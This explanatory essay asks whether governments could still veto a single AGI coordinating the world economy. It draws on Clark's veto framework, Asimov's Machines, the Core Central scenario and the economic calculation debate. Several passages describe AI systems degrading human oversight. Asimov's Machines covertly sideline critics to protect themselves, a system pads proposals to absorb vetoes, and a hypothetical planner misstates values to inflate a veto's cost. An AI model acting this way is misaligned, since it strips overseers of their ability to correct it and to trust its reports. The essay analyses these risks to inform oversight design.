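# A world economy run by a single AGI, and whether governments could still veto it

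## What the arrangement is and what counts as an effective veto

A world economy run by a single AGI is a hypothetical arrangement in which one AI system coordinates production, investment and trade everywhere, while human governments still make social law and keep the right to veto what the system does. An AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. In this arrangement, it decides what farms and factories produce, where, and for whom.

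No AGI runs the world economy today. Novelists imagined such an arrangement long ago, and economists have argued for about a century over whether anyone could plan on that scale. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note that the research group Forethought labels work in progress, describes one way something similar could arise. In its scenario, the first project to build AGI automates 99% or more of the economy and becomes a de facto world government. How much governments would still govern in such a world depends mostly on their veto. That word covers several different powers, and a government could hold all of them in law and still be unable to stop anything.

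### What the system decides and what governments keep

The coordinating system makes four kinds of decision. It sets production, deciding how much steel or vaccine each plant makes each month and from which inputs. It directs investment, choosing which mines, power lines and factories to build and which to close. It runs logistics, including ships, warehouses and routes. It also allocates credit, deciding who may use resources now in return for output later. Today millions of firms, banks and shippers make these decisions separately, and prices connect them. Under this arrangement, one system makes them all and sends instructions over computing networks directly to plants, ports and payment systems.

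Governments keep control of social regulation, which covers family, health, education, safety and labour. The coordinating system must plan within these rules. For example, a legal maximum working week limits every production plan that needs human labour.

The two fields overlap. Closing a town's only large employer is an investment decision, but it will affect the town's clinics and schools within a year. The closure may also break no rule. Social law sets general limits in advance, so the veto's remaining role is to block particular decisions that stay within those limits but are unacceptable to the people who must live with them.

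It is not clear that governments keep the right to choose the coordinating system's goal. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) uses "human sovereignty" to mean that people need not perform every task but remain responsible for goals, normative boundaries, interpreting exceptions and the final override. The arrangement here gives governments less than that, only the override and some of the boundaries. A right of veto does not by itself include a right to rewrite the objective that somebody set for the system.

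### Three versions

In the advisory version, the coordinating system only draws up plans, and people carry out the ones they approve. In the window version, it announces each decision, waits a fixed time (say 72 hours), and then acts unless someone with the right to object has objected. In the autonomous version, it acts immediately, and governments find out as it acts or afterwards.

These versions differ in what happens when officials do nothing. An advisory plan lapses. Under a review window, the plan takes effect unless someone objects in time. In the autonomous version, the AGI has already acted, so an objector has to undo the action, which is usually harder than preventing it.

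The advisory version legally gives governments the strongest veto, but that may not last. If the system's plan for next month's food shipments is the only one anyone has, officials who refuse it must come up with their own, and officials who can't will sign. An advisory arrangement can become a window arrangement this way without any change in the law.

The number of decisions has the same effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the coordinating system makes ten million decisions a day and that 10,000 officials can each read 50 of them. The officials can read 500,000, or one in twenty. Someone has to choose which ones, and if the coordinating system does, the officials' view of the system depends on what it selects.

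### Four powers that share one name

In a hypothetical case, the coordinating system plans to close a fertiliser plant in one country and send the plant's gas to a chip factory in another. The first country's government objects. What can that government do?

A government with a power of approval can prevent the closure by refusing consent beforehand. This is the sense of "veto" closest to constitutional law, where a president refuses to sign a bill. A government with a power of suspension can freeze the closure for a month while everything else carries on, but this doesn't decide whether the closure eventually happens.

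A power of redirection lets a government change what the system must do while it keeps running. For example, the government could order it to keep national fertiliser output above a certain level and find the gas elsewhere. Redirection requires the most knowledge of the four powers, because whoever gives the order has to know what to ask for. The system will then replan everything else around the new constraint, which may move the shortage to a country that had no part in the dispute.

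Shutdown, the largest power, turns off the whole coordinating system. It is nearly useless in a dispute over closing one fertiliser plant, because to stop the closure the government would also have to stop shipping, credit and electricity scheduling. A government that can only shut the system down has no practical way to block most of what it is likely to object to.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) defines the veto as a standing power to modify, cap, suspend or terminate an AI system's goal, or the system itself, at any time and for any reason. This definition includes redirection (modifying and capping), suspension and termination, but not advance approval. The omission fits a system that is already running and that people can interrupt. Governments also lack the power of advance approval in the autonomous version of the arrangement, where they can only redirect, suspend or terminate the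 system.

### What a veto needs in order to work

A veto is effective if its holders would use it when it was needed and if using it would change what happens. This definition excludes a right that nobody would dare to use and an order that would have no effect.

Five conditions follow from it.

1. Knowing. The veto-holders (the few people or bodies who can exercise the veto) learn of the act and understand what it would do. A live feed of every instruction the system issues would not be enough, because nobody could read it.
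2. Deciding in time. They reach a judgement before the act becomes irreversible. The relevant clock is the coordinating system's, and a parliament's normal timetable may be far too slow for it.
3. Agreeing. Enough of them reach the *same* judgement to satisfy the voting rule.
4. Being able to carry it out. They have the legal authority, a physical means of stopping or changing the act, and people with access to that means.
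5. Being able to bear the cost. The population can live through what follows. This depends on fallback capacity, the share of economic activity that could continue without the coordinating system.

The voting rule does a lot of work in the agreement condition. If any single government can veto, agreement is automatic, and the coordinating system may spend its time stuck between objections. If ten governments must all consent, and each has an independent 95% chance of consenting in a case that warrants it, the chance that all ten do is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. (Those numbers are assumptions as well. Real governments would not be independent, since allies vote together and rivals vote apart.)

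Officials will hesitate to use the veto if they expect it to empty the shops. If they use it without foreseeing the shortages, they may reverse it within days.

### Capacity and propensity

Clark's paper is a single-author preprint from August 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. Clark is a mathematician and computer scientist at Eastern University in Pennsylvania. His definition of effective veto-power is still useful for sorting the five conditions. He defines it as the product of capacity and propensity. Capacity is whether people can physically and institutionally carry out the override, or in his words, whether "the switch exists and can be thrown". Propensity is how likely those who hold the veto are to use it. He adds that the product is shorthand and that he assumes no numerical scale for capacity.

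Being able to carry out the veto is capacity, plainly. Clark puts information and coordination under propensity, because they affect which reasons for intervening come up and whether those reasons lead to action. That places knowing and agreeing there. Bearing the cost goes with them. One thing a system can do about a veto, in Clark's account, is to become indispensable, so that people grow less likely to intervene although nobody has touched the switch. (The weakness he names in this strategy is that people may build substitutes, which is fallback capacity under another name.)

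Failure to decide in time is harder to classify as a failure of capacity or propensity. A late decision usually means that the switch worked but nobody used it while it mattered, which is a failure of propensity. But if the law gives a council six hours to object and the council cannot lawfully meet in under two days, it never had the power to object, so this seems better classified as a failure of capacity.

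So four of the five conditions fall wholly or mostly under propensity. A switch that works settles one.

Even the capacity to veto is less secure than it looks. Clark points out that where an AI system depends on people for its physical upkeep, their capacity to intervene consists largely of being able to stop providing power, hardware and maintenance. But a coordinating system that runs the world's production also schedules its own electricity and orders its own chips. People might still own the power stations, but whether they could cut off power to the system alone, without its cooperation, depends on how the grid is engineered. That could change from year to year as operators automate more of the grid.

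Clark's measure needs one adjustment to fit the definition of an effective veto, because propensity in his sense falls whenever intervention becomes less likely, even for a good reason. If the coordinating system performs well for ten years, governments will step in less often, and their veto-power as he measures it will decline even though they would act tomorrow if something went wrong. Clark therefore separates trust from capture. In trust, the veto holders keep their full capacity to intervene and an undegraded view of the system, but choose to leave it alone. In capture, the system has damaged their information, their options or their ability to coordinate, so their veto is only formal. He uses the distinction in a larger argument that a capable system certain of its goal gains from lowering propensity, almost whatever the goal is.

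Informed non-intervention and capture look the same from outside, because the veto goes unused for years in both cases. Counting vetoes therefore gives an observer little evidence of which is happening. It is more useful to ask whether the holders would use the veto if it were warranted, and the definition covers this with the words "when it was needed". Clark also accepts an awkward consequence of his test. Once the holders can no longer evaluate what the system does, they cannot make an informed choice not to intervene, so the test counts every fall in their propensity to veto as capture, even if the system has deceived nobody. Officials who cannot follow a plan for the world's gas supply may feel that they trust the system, but they do not meet Clark's standard for trust.

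### A worked example

If a situation arises in which governments ought to use the veto, each condition in the table has some probability of holding, given that the conditions above it hold. All the probabilities are invented.

| Condition | Factor | Assumed probability | Chance of an effective veto if this condition were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Propensity | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| Deciding in time | Mostly propensity | 0.7 | 0.22 |
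| Agreeing | Propensity | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Being able to carry it out | Capacity | 0.9 | 0.17 |
| Being able to bear the cost | Propensity | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The veto works only if all five hold, so the probabilities multiply:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.15

The veto fails about six times in seven. Four of its five conditions hold more often than not and the other holds about half the time, so an auditor who checked them one at a time might well pass the arrangement as sound.

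The last column gives the overall chance that a veto would work if governments made one condition certain and left the others unchanged. A perfect switch would raise that chance from 0.15 to 0.17. Having enough fallback capacity to make the consequences bearable every time would double it to 0.30, which is still poor. For the veto to work nine times in ten, each condition would have to hold about 98% of the time.

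Some of this could be an artefact of multiplying. Multiplying the five figures is correct if they are conditional probabilities, where each takes the earlier conditions as given. If they were estimated separately, as overall frequencies, multiplying them is correct only if the conditions are independent, and they probably aren't. A visible famine, for example, would help officials know about the problem, act quickly and agree. Read as separate frequencies, the same five numbers are compatible with anything from 0 (the conditions never all hold on the same occasion) to 0.5 (they coincide as often as possible). The 0.15 figure is therefore not robust, but the ceiling is, because a veto cannot work more often than its least likely condition holds.

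Governments might also get more than one try. Five independent attempts, each with a 15% chance of success, would give a 56% chance that at least one succeeds. Repeated attempts help against a bad policy that lasts for months, but not against an irreversible act. Independence is doubtful here too, because a country that lacks fallback capacity this week will still lack it next week.

### How far today's economy is from this

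A long way, on the available evidence, although the usual figures measure something rather different.

The best official series comes from the United States, where the Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% said yes from December 2025 to May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that reproduces the bureau's later releases, gives 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026 and 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November.

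Those last two figures cannot safely be compared because an executive order led the U.S. Census Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its survey question starting 19 October (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the survey it collected over the following two weeks, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*), though nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise.

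Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison's average of the six surveys to 4 October puts AI use at 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when weighted by employment. In the European Union, about 30% of firms with ten or more employees have adopted AI, according to European Commission figures reported in Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană*.

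A firm can count as using AI even when the use is light and has had little effect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, put the share of firms actively using AI much higher, at 69%. Yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over three years, and the executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

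What bears on the arrangement is delegation, meaning how often AI decides or acts with no person approving, and here the evidence is thinner and comes from less neutral places. A Commission survey of small and medium-sized European firms in October 2026 found 42% using AI or "algorithmic management", software that helps managers with tasks, schedules and staffing. Of these companies 90% said that people take the decisions and 2% used fully automated systems, according to Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru*. (The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* gives the 2% as a share of decisions, which is a different quantity. It is tiny either way.)

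A Deloitte survey of 3,500 business leaders in 25 countries found a higher figure. IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026) reports that 40% of organisations let AI make decisions or act without human approval to some or a moderate extent, and that at 23% it was unclear who is responsible for a bad outcome. "To some extent" could cover a chatbot that issues refunds. In a Goldman Sachs survey reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*, only 18% of small American firms that use AI use agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The respondents were graduates of the bank's own training programme, so they are not a representative sample.

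These surveys describe many separate tools inside separate firms, not a single coordinating system, and a firm that dislikes its scheduling software can generally go back to a spreadsheet. They also do not show what would happen if people tried to overrule the tools. Gondauri and Batiashvili note that a firm can use AI without delegating anything economically important to it, and that comparable worldwide data on delegated tasks and human override do not yet exist.

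## Two imagined worlds run by one machine: Asimov's Machines and Core Central

Nobody has built an economy like this, so the fullest descriptions of one come from fiction. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), giant computers run the world's economy and an elected politician suspects that something has gone wrong with them. In 2022, seven researchers in Cambridge imagined Core Central, a world in which one AGI helps to run nearly every government. In both worlds, people live in peace and have enough to eat, but they lose much of their power to overrule the machine without anyone taking it by force.

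### Four Machines and some small errors

Asimov's story takes place in 2052. Four Regions (Eastern, Tropic, European and Northern) have replaced nations and formed a federation, and Stephen Byerley is finishing his second term as its World Co-ordinator. Each Region has a Machine, a vast calculating robot that works out what the Region's mines, farms and factories should produce. No police force enforces the Machines' instructions and an executive can ignore them, so they are legally advisory. People follow them because they expect to do worse otherwise.

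Byerley has noticed some errors. World Steel has made 20,000 long tons too much, and the Mexican Canal is two months late. The mines at Almaden in Spain have produced too little mercury since the spring, and a food plant at Tientsin in China has been laying people off. None of this does much harm, but Byerley worries because the Machines shouldn't make errors at all, and he believes only they are preventing another war.

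Byerley first asks Vincent Silver, research director at the company responsible for the Machines, to have them checked. Silver says no human could do it, because mathematicians designed one robot brain, used it to help design a more complicated one, and continued this way for about ten steps. So Byerley and Silver give a Machine its own steel decision and what happened afterwards, and ask it to explain the difference. It replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

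Byerley then visits the four officials who run the Regions under him, and each has a local excuse. Ching, in Shanghai, calls his job largely a sinecure and puts waste at less than 0.1% of output. Byerley replies that it was nearer 0.001% in the Machine's first years, so it may have risen a hundredfold. Ching blames complexity, because the East has expanded its yeast industry twentyfold. Ngoma, in the Tropics, remembers that an engineer miscalculated. Szegeczowska, in Geneva, suspects that the mine's owners never consulted the Machine. Mackenzie, in Ottawa, knows more robotics than the others and rules out false data, because a Machine rejects any figure that doesn't fit everything else it has learned. It would refuse to plan Iowa's farming around an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit.

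Officials would gain little by comparing the four Machines' answers as a check, because each Machine treats the other three's results as correct in its own calculations, so a fault in one would spread to all of them. For oversight, the four are close to being a single system.

### How disobedience becomes data

Byerley links the errors to the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful people who dislike taking orders from the Machines. Its members were involved in the steel surplus, the late canal and the trouble at Almaden. He decides that they are ignoring correct instructions in order to discredit the Machines. He proposes to outlaw the Society, remove its members from responsible posts, and make every future executive swear that they don't belong to it.

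Susan Calvin, a psychologist of robots and an old friend of his, tells him that this won't work because nobody can disobey a Machine in any way that matters. When an executive departs from an instruction, the departure goes into the data for the next calculation. The Machine learns how far this person tends to stray and in which direction, and shifts its next instruction by the same amount the other way. When the executive disobeys again, that produces the result the Machine was aiming for.

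As a made-up example, suppose the best output for a steel mill is 100,000 tons a month and its director always makes 20,000 tons more than he is told to. The Machine predicts this and orders 80,000 tons, so he makes 100,000 and believes he has defied it. In general, if *x* is the best output and *d* is the predicted deviation, the Machine orders *x* − *d* and gets *x*.

The method has two limits that Calvin doesn't discuss. It cancels only the predictable part of disobedience, so if the director's excess varies between 10,000 and 30,000 tons, output will vary by 20,000 tons whatever the Machine orders. It also can't steer a director who ignores his instructions and makes 120,000 tons every month, though a Machine that plans for the whole Region can still order 20,000 tons less from another mill. Opponents would have to be both unpredictable and numerous to escape the Machine's control completely.

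Asimov applies this only to executives, but it would work on some vetoes too. Suppose a government reliably cuts every proposed port expansion by a fifth. A coordinating system aiming for 100 new berths will propose 125. The government uses its power of redirection every time, but the system still gets the berths it planned for. A long list of vetoes is therefore no better evidence of control than an absence of vetoes. Governments could object at random, but they would then block good plans as well as bad ones. Shutdown is harder to get around, because the system can't pad a proposal to allow for being switched off.

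If the Machines can absorb disobedience, though, there shouldn't have been any errors. Calvin concludes that the errors are deliberate. Asimov's robots obey a First Law that forbids them to harm a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. She reasons that the Machines, which work for everyone, apply the law to humanity as a whole. Economic disruption harms humanity, and its most likely cause is the destruction of the Machines. They therefore protect themselves first, by arranging small failures around the people who might destroy them.

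Those people lose influence but very little else. Rama Vrasayana, who ran an iodine plant, goes out of business when a more efficient one opens in the same city, and takes a less responsible job at the new plant. Francisco Villafranca, the canal engineer, is offered a junior position and resigns. The company at Almaden is selling its mines. An essay on the story in Deseret News (2026) notes that Byerley can't imagine the computers acting against political opponents. He sees the same failures as Calvin but thinks they result from his opponents' disobedience.

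Calvin admits that she is guessing, and no character tests her guess. Two details favour it. No one reports that Vrasayana disobeyed the Machine, which allowed the rival plant and didn't warn him to modernise. Villafranca insists that he followed the Machine faithfully and that it gave him a different answer the first time. His superiors ran his data again, got an answer that contradicted his, and concluded that he was making excuses. If they had kept an independent record of the original answer, they could have found out which of the two was wrong.

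### Which condition fails first

Of the five conditions for an effective veto, knowing fails first. Byerley learns that the errors exist but can't learn what they are for. Silver can't inspect the Machines and the Machines won't explain themselves. The officials closest to the errors think them trivial. As a result he prepares to use his powers against the Machines' opponents. (Calvin predicts that he would run into trouble at every step. She doesn't explain why the Machines would shield their own critics, but a purge would presumably hurt more people than their own method does.)

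The errors have gone on for months, so governments would have time for a veto. They would have trouble agreeing on one, though, because none of the four regional officials sees anything to object to.

How well people could cope without the Machines depends on where they live. Ngoma says the Tropics could manage, though more slowly. The East has 1.7 billion people and feeds them largely on yeast, in more than two thousand strains. Many strains need particular vitamins or amino acids to survive, and the Machine forecasts the demand for all of it. Switching it off there could cause hunger within a season. Byerley is also unlikely to order a shutdown, because he tells Calvin that the destruction of the Machines is what would most likely disrupt the economy.

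The capacity to refuse survives on paper to the end. Calvin thinks that it is worthless, because the Machines control the economy and would deal with any new opponent as they deal with the Society. By the test in Clark's paper this is capture, even though the Machines have told no outright lie that anyone can point to. (Researchers have since turned the question of whether a well-meaning system would let people stop it into a formal model, the off-switch game.)

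Another weakness is that Byerley, who holds the veto, may be a robot himself. An earlier story in the book leaves the question open, and Calvin later says she thinks he was. If she is right, he obeys the same laws as the Machines he oversees. That may make him honest, but he would be a poor check on any fault in those laws.

### Core Central's tree of cores

The second world began as an entry in the *Worldbuilding competition* run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The competition asked for hopeful but plausible accounts of the year 2045, and 144 teams entered. The entry, by a team of seven from two Cambridge research centres, took joint second place. One of the centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), summarised it in *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). Two of the seven, John Burden and Henry Shevlin, explained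 their choices at length in an episode of the institute's *Imagine* podcast, and a third, Lara Mani, joined them for part of it.

In their world, AGI has existed for five years. Core Central sits at the top and runs on a supercomputer buried in an unclaimed part of Antarctica. Below it are continental and regional "cores", and others that specialise in fields such as health, education or the economy. Burden explains in a CSER announcement that regional cores gather information and hand tasks to specialised cores, which work out how best to do them. Each core has a lot of freedom because signals take time to cross the world, and the delay is very long for a mind that fast. The design is modelled on the octopus, which has much of its nervous system in its arms.

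Most people rarely notice the cores, which are too alien to talk to. People deal instead with Avatars, friendlier and often embodied systems that work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. The Avatars stay in constant contact with the cores.

Governments in Core Central's world have let the system into health and education as well as production. Asimov's world reaches a similar point less openly. Calvin supposes that the Machines may be steering humanity towards a farming society, an entirely urban one, or one based on caste, without telling anybody. Social regulation doesn't stay with governments in either world, whether because they invited the system in or because control of the economy was enough to decide the rest.

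### Why every country joins

No one conquers anybody in Core Central. Trading blocs in Europe, Africa and South America grow into closer federations, and some governments start to use the cores in their own decisions. Because the same system serves several governments, it looks for choices that suit all of them, and they find themselves cooperating almost by accident. Other countries see the results and join. By 2043, according to the podcast, every government has done so. (CSER's summary has the integration as "near worldwide" in 2045.)

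Burden and Shevlin's reason for this is that the cores visibly raise living standards, and a leader whose neighbours are getting richer will find it very hard to hold out, especially in the short term. They expect small countries to welcome a system that represents them, historically powerful ones to lose standing, and dictators to lose most. But the pressure on holdouts creates what one of them calls "a bit of a power disparity", and he says he still isn't sure how he feels about that part of their world.

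An invented example shows why he might be uneasy. Ten countries value their independence at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 points. If *k* others have already joined, joining leaves a country *k* + 0.5 points better off than staying out, before subtracting the value of its independence. The country that puts no value on independence joins first and gains half a point. That raises the advantage of joining to 1.5 points, which is enough for the country that values independence at 1, and the rest follow one at a time until all ten are in.

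Whether they are better off depends on where the advantage comes from. If all of it is a gain to members, the last country to join gains 9.5 points by giving up independence it valued at 9, and every country is better off. But suppose half of it is a loss to outsiders, as trade and investment move to the members. Each member then ends up only 4.75 points above where it would have been if nobody had joined, and the five countries that valued their independence at 5 or more are worse off overall. Joining was still the better choice for each of them. The last to join is 4.25 points down, but it would have been 4.75 down had it stayed out. To get back what they lost, these five would need all ten to leave together, and the other five would refuse.

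Burden and Shevlin don't say how much outsiders lose. If they lose nothing, the snowball is harmless on these assumptions. If they lose a lot, every government keeps its right to leave but none can afford to use it. The first condition to fail in Core Central is therefore that governments can bear the cost of leaving, and it can fail even when everyone understands what is happening.

The same thing happens to individuals. The cores collect a great deal of data, and the team assumed that people could opt out. But people who opt in might get more from the system, so the two researchers expect people to have a strong incentive to share their data.

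By 2045 the countries are about to vote on merging into one. One of the researchers describes the vote as close to symbolic, as if the European Union were to federalise after its economies had already grown together. But the vote matters more legally, because a government can at least try to withdraw before the merger, while withdrawing afterwards would be secession.

### Inspectors, and what they can't inspect

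The Preservation and Alignment Organisation (PAO), a United Nations agency, oversees Core Central. Its staff of about 10,000 humans work alongside parts of the AI system. PAO officers, both humans and Avatars, make sure that Core Central takes the values of different cultures into account, and they watch for lower cores that drift from their purpose. Core Central would probably treat such a core like a cancer and remove it.

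This is more than Byerley had. The team also gave its world "intent analysis", a technique that reveals what a system plans to do before it acts. In the podcast they discuss an imaginary copyright-enforcement AI that deletes music from people's memories. Inspectors who knew only its goal of protecting musicians might approve, but they would stop it if they could see the plan. Intent analysis would do much to meet the condition of knowing, though Burden and Shevlin concede that nobody can yet specify how it would work and that a system might deceive itself about its own intentions.

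The PAO is poorly placed to check Core Central. CSER describes it as the first social institution that an AI system created, and some of its inspectors belong to the system they inspect. It mainly looks for cores that stray from Core Central. In the interview, the researchers say it can only keep things running as they are and can't be responsible for getting the system's aims right in the first place. If Core Central's own aims were slightly wrong, an efficient PAO would help it remove the cores that disagreed.

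The researchers also say that the system always looks ahead, tries to bring the world closer together, and sometimes does unpopular things that lead people to accept its longer view. Calvin says much the same of the Machines. The voters about to decide on the merger have therefore spent years under the influence of a system that favours unity, which makes their consent weaker evidence than it looks.

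Both researchers take the danger of totalitarianism seriously. The answer given in the interview is for people to keep the AI in check and for the AI to restrain the worst in people. Mani was more concerned about sameness, and says the lower cores existed partly so that regions with very different needs would not all be treated the same way.

They chose a single AGI anyway because two seemed worse. Two powerful systems could both aim to help humanity but differ slightly over how, and if each pursued its own approach hard enough, people could be caught in the conflict. That fear is reasonable, but it also counts against having only one AGI. If small differences in values are that dangerous between two AGIs, a small difference between one AGI and the people it serves should be dangerous too, and those people would have no rival AGI to turn to.

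A second system would also have been the obvious fallback. The nearest thing left in 2045 is a minority who oppose integration and want their own local AIs, less intelligent and separate from the cores. Asked what will happen to them, the researchers reply that ideally whatever makes them want this would be "addressed and fixed", but accept that secessionist movements won't just disappear. This minority is useful to anyone who hopes to keep a veto, because a country that could run on its local AI for a year would be in a position to say no to Core Central.

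### Peace and plenty

The case for living in either world is strong. Byerley says that famine, unemployment and war have ended, and that nobody fights over who owns the factories because every owner would run them the same way. In Core Central, people no longer need to work to live, so they study or take up hobbies. A central system can also act on climate change and nuclear weapons, while separate governments each wait for the others to act first. Shevlin and Burden also hope that it could be more efficient than capitalism, although the people in their world still argue about whether a system that optimises what it can measure will neglect the rest.

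Calvin adds an argument about freedom. When Byerley objects that mankind has lost its say in its own future, she replies that it never had one. She says people were always at the mercy of the weather, wars and economic forces they didn't understand, and now the Machines understand those forces and mean well. People who defend a deliberate handover to AI today sometimes argue in a similar way. But the Machines adapt to resistance, which makes them much more like a government than like the weather. Floods don't adjust to a farmer's habit of building dams.

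Asimov seems to have sided with Calvin. In *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, Reger traces a liking for ever larger political units through most of Asimov's work, and quotes a 1987 editorial in which Asimov said he would choose a distant bureaucrat over a neighbourhood bully. The story appeared five years after the founding of the United Nations, when world government looked more plausible than it did soon afterwards.

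None of this is evidence that such a world would be peaceful. Asimov's Machines are benevolent because he gave them the First Law, and no engineer today can install anything like it. The competition's rules required a 2045 that had no major wars and was not dystopian, so every entrant had to describe a bright future, whatever its politics. The institute itself says that "worldbuilding is not prediction".

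A story can show that a set of assumptions is consistent. Asimov's story is a counterexample to the claim that a veto is safe as long as nobody repeals it and the system is benevolent, even if nothing like the story ever happens. It can't establish how likely such an outcome is, or how accurately a real system would have to predict people before it could compensate for their disobedience.

It also doesn't prove that the harm would stay small. Calvin believes that a Machine will hurt a person only as little as it must to protect the many. In Asimov's 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*, two robots let a plot to make the Earth slowly uninhabitable go ahead. Reger explains that they judge humanity will be better off if it has to leave. Their reasoning is close to Calvin's, but the harm they accept as necessary is the loss of a habitable Earth.

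Both worlds also assume that the planning works. Mackenzie mentions one exception, the buyers who grade cotton by pulling out a tuft, feeling it and sometimes touching it with their tongues. They can't explain how they do it, so nobody can give the Machine the data it would need to replace them.

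## Whether one system could plan an economy: the calculation debate and Chile's Cybersyn

Asimov's Machines and Core Central are fictional, and they plan well because they were written that way. Economists have argued since 1920 over whether any central planner could do so in practice. If an AGI planned badly, governments would have more reason to use their veto. If it planned well, it would know the economic cost of each objection, which governments may not know.

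### Prices, trial and error, and the man on the spot

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises considered an economy in which the community owns every factory, mine and field. Mises accepted that consumer goods could still have exchange rates (one cigar for five cigarettes, say) and even a kind of money, because citizens would receive coupons for beer, tobacco and cinema tickets and trade them with each other. But nobody would buy or sell blast furnaces, so they would have no price. A farmer living alone can weigh pasture against hunting without prices, but he argued that a planner can't compare damming a river for electricity with extending a coal mine, because each project uses up steel, labour and machinery over many years and there is no common unit to add them up in.

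The Polish economist Oskar Lange credited Mises with forcing socialists to take the problem seriously, but replied in 1936 and 1937 that a planning board could set the missing prices itself. For example, the board would announce a price for steel and let factory managers respond. It would then raise the price if steel ran short and lower it if steel piled up.

One of Friedrich Hayek's two objections, summarised in Jacek Kochanowicz's 1990 foreword to Mises's essay, was that Lange hadn't explained what would motivate managers or stop them cheating. Hayek argued that the planning board would need a large number of controllers to check whether each manager had picked the best combination of inputs.

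The other, more famous objection comes from Hayek (1945), who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the data for a plan never exist in one place. A shipper knows which tramp steamers are sailing half empty this week, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Statistics lose such knowledge because they lump together things whose differences in location or quality may matter. Prices get around this problem. When tin becomes scarce, its users don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. They see that it costs more and use less. Hayek concluded that many decisions have to stay with the "man on the spot".

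Hayek accepted that one mind with all the data could solve the planner's problem by logic alone, attaching to each scarce resource a number that reflects its importance to the whole plan. Economists now call this number a shadow price, the value that a planner's calculation gives to one more unit of the resource. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed how the calculation itself produces these numbers. That answers much of Mises's objection, since a blast furnace can have a price without anyone selling it.

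### A small plan and the cost of a rule

Suppose an economy makes two goods, A and B, and its planner values a unit of A at 3 and a unit of B at 2. (All the numbers are assumed.) Each unit of A takes 2 units of power and 1 of labour, and each unit of B takes 1 of each. There are 100 units of power and 80 of labour. The planner therefore has to

maximise 3A + 2B, with 2A + B ≤ 100 and A + B ≤ 80.

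The best plan uses all the power and labour to make 20 of A and 60 of B, for a value of 180. With one more unit of power, the planner could make 21 of A and 59 of B, worth 181, so the shadow price of power is 1. With one more unit of labour, it could make 19 of A and 62 of B, also worth 181, so the shadow price of labour is 1.

Now a government uses its power over social regulation to cap A at 10, perhaps because making A is dangerous work.

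| | No rule | A capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Units of A | 20 | 10 |
| Units of B | 60 | 70 |
| Total value | 180 | 170 |
| Power left idle | 0 | 10 |
| Shadow price of power | 1 | 0 |
| Shadow price of labour | 1 | 2 |

The rule costs 10. Anyone can work that out on paper with two goods, but with millions of goods only the coordinating system would have the model needed to do it. A government without its own model would therefore have to rely on that system's figure for what a veto would cost.

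Publishing the shadow prices wouldn't fix this, because they are reliable only for small changes and vetoes are often large. A ministry that had the prices would calculate that cutting A by 10 loses 30 in value but frees 20 units of power and 10 of labour, worth 30 at the published prices, and conclude that the rule causes no net loss. The actual net loss is 10, because labour runs out first and half the freed power goes unused.

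The system could also lie without changing the plan. Suppose it tells the government that A is worth 3.9. The best plan is still 20 of A and 60 of B, but the reported cost of the cap rises from 10 to 19. Any stated value for A between 2 and 4 gives the same plan, while the reported cost rises from 0 to 20 across that range. A system that wanted to discourage a veto could state a value close to 4.

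The government isn't entirely helpless. Checking a plan of this kind is much easier than finding it. Under the cap, the system can report shadow prices of 0 for power, 2 for labour and 1 for the cap itself. An official first checks that at these prices neither good is worth more than the inputs it uses, counting the cap as an input to A. Multiplying each price by its limit then gives 0 × 100 + 2 × 80 + 1 × 10 = 170. No plan can beat that total, and the system's plan reaches it. But this only proves that the answer follows from the inputs, and the official still needs somebody else to say whether a unit of A really takes 2 units of power. (A rival system could supply a second opinion, which is one argument for having several.)

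The figure of 10 also excludes the rule's intended benefit. If the planner's values ignore injuries at work, a cap that prevents them will always look like a pure loss.

### What faster computers settle

A lack of computing power used to be a serious objection to planning, but it no longer is. Most planning models start from an equation that Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, *x* = *Ax* + *d*. Here *d* lists what people want to consume, *A* lists how much of each good is needed to make a unit of each other good, and *x* is what the economy must produce in total, including steel for the lorries that carry the steel. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) solved the equation on invented data for up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods, using one desktop computer and taking under 20 seconds each time.

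Solving this equation gives the quantities needed to supply a fixed list of goods when each good has only one production method. Planning also requires choosing between methods, which was the problem Mises raised. That choice requires optimisation, as in the plan for A and B, which takes more computation at scale.

Samothrakis proposes a planner that recalculates every night, after asking each production unit how much milk it needs for one pound of cheese, then two, then three. He accepts that the objection about knowledge is "still very valid" but thinks it matters little for food, shelter and electricity, because most people want similar things and their wants change slowly. He leaves scarce goods to the market and assumes that everyone involved has an interest in cooperating. Most of the remaining debate is about these concessions.

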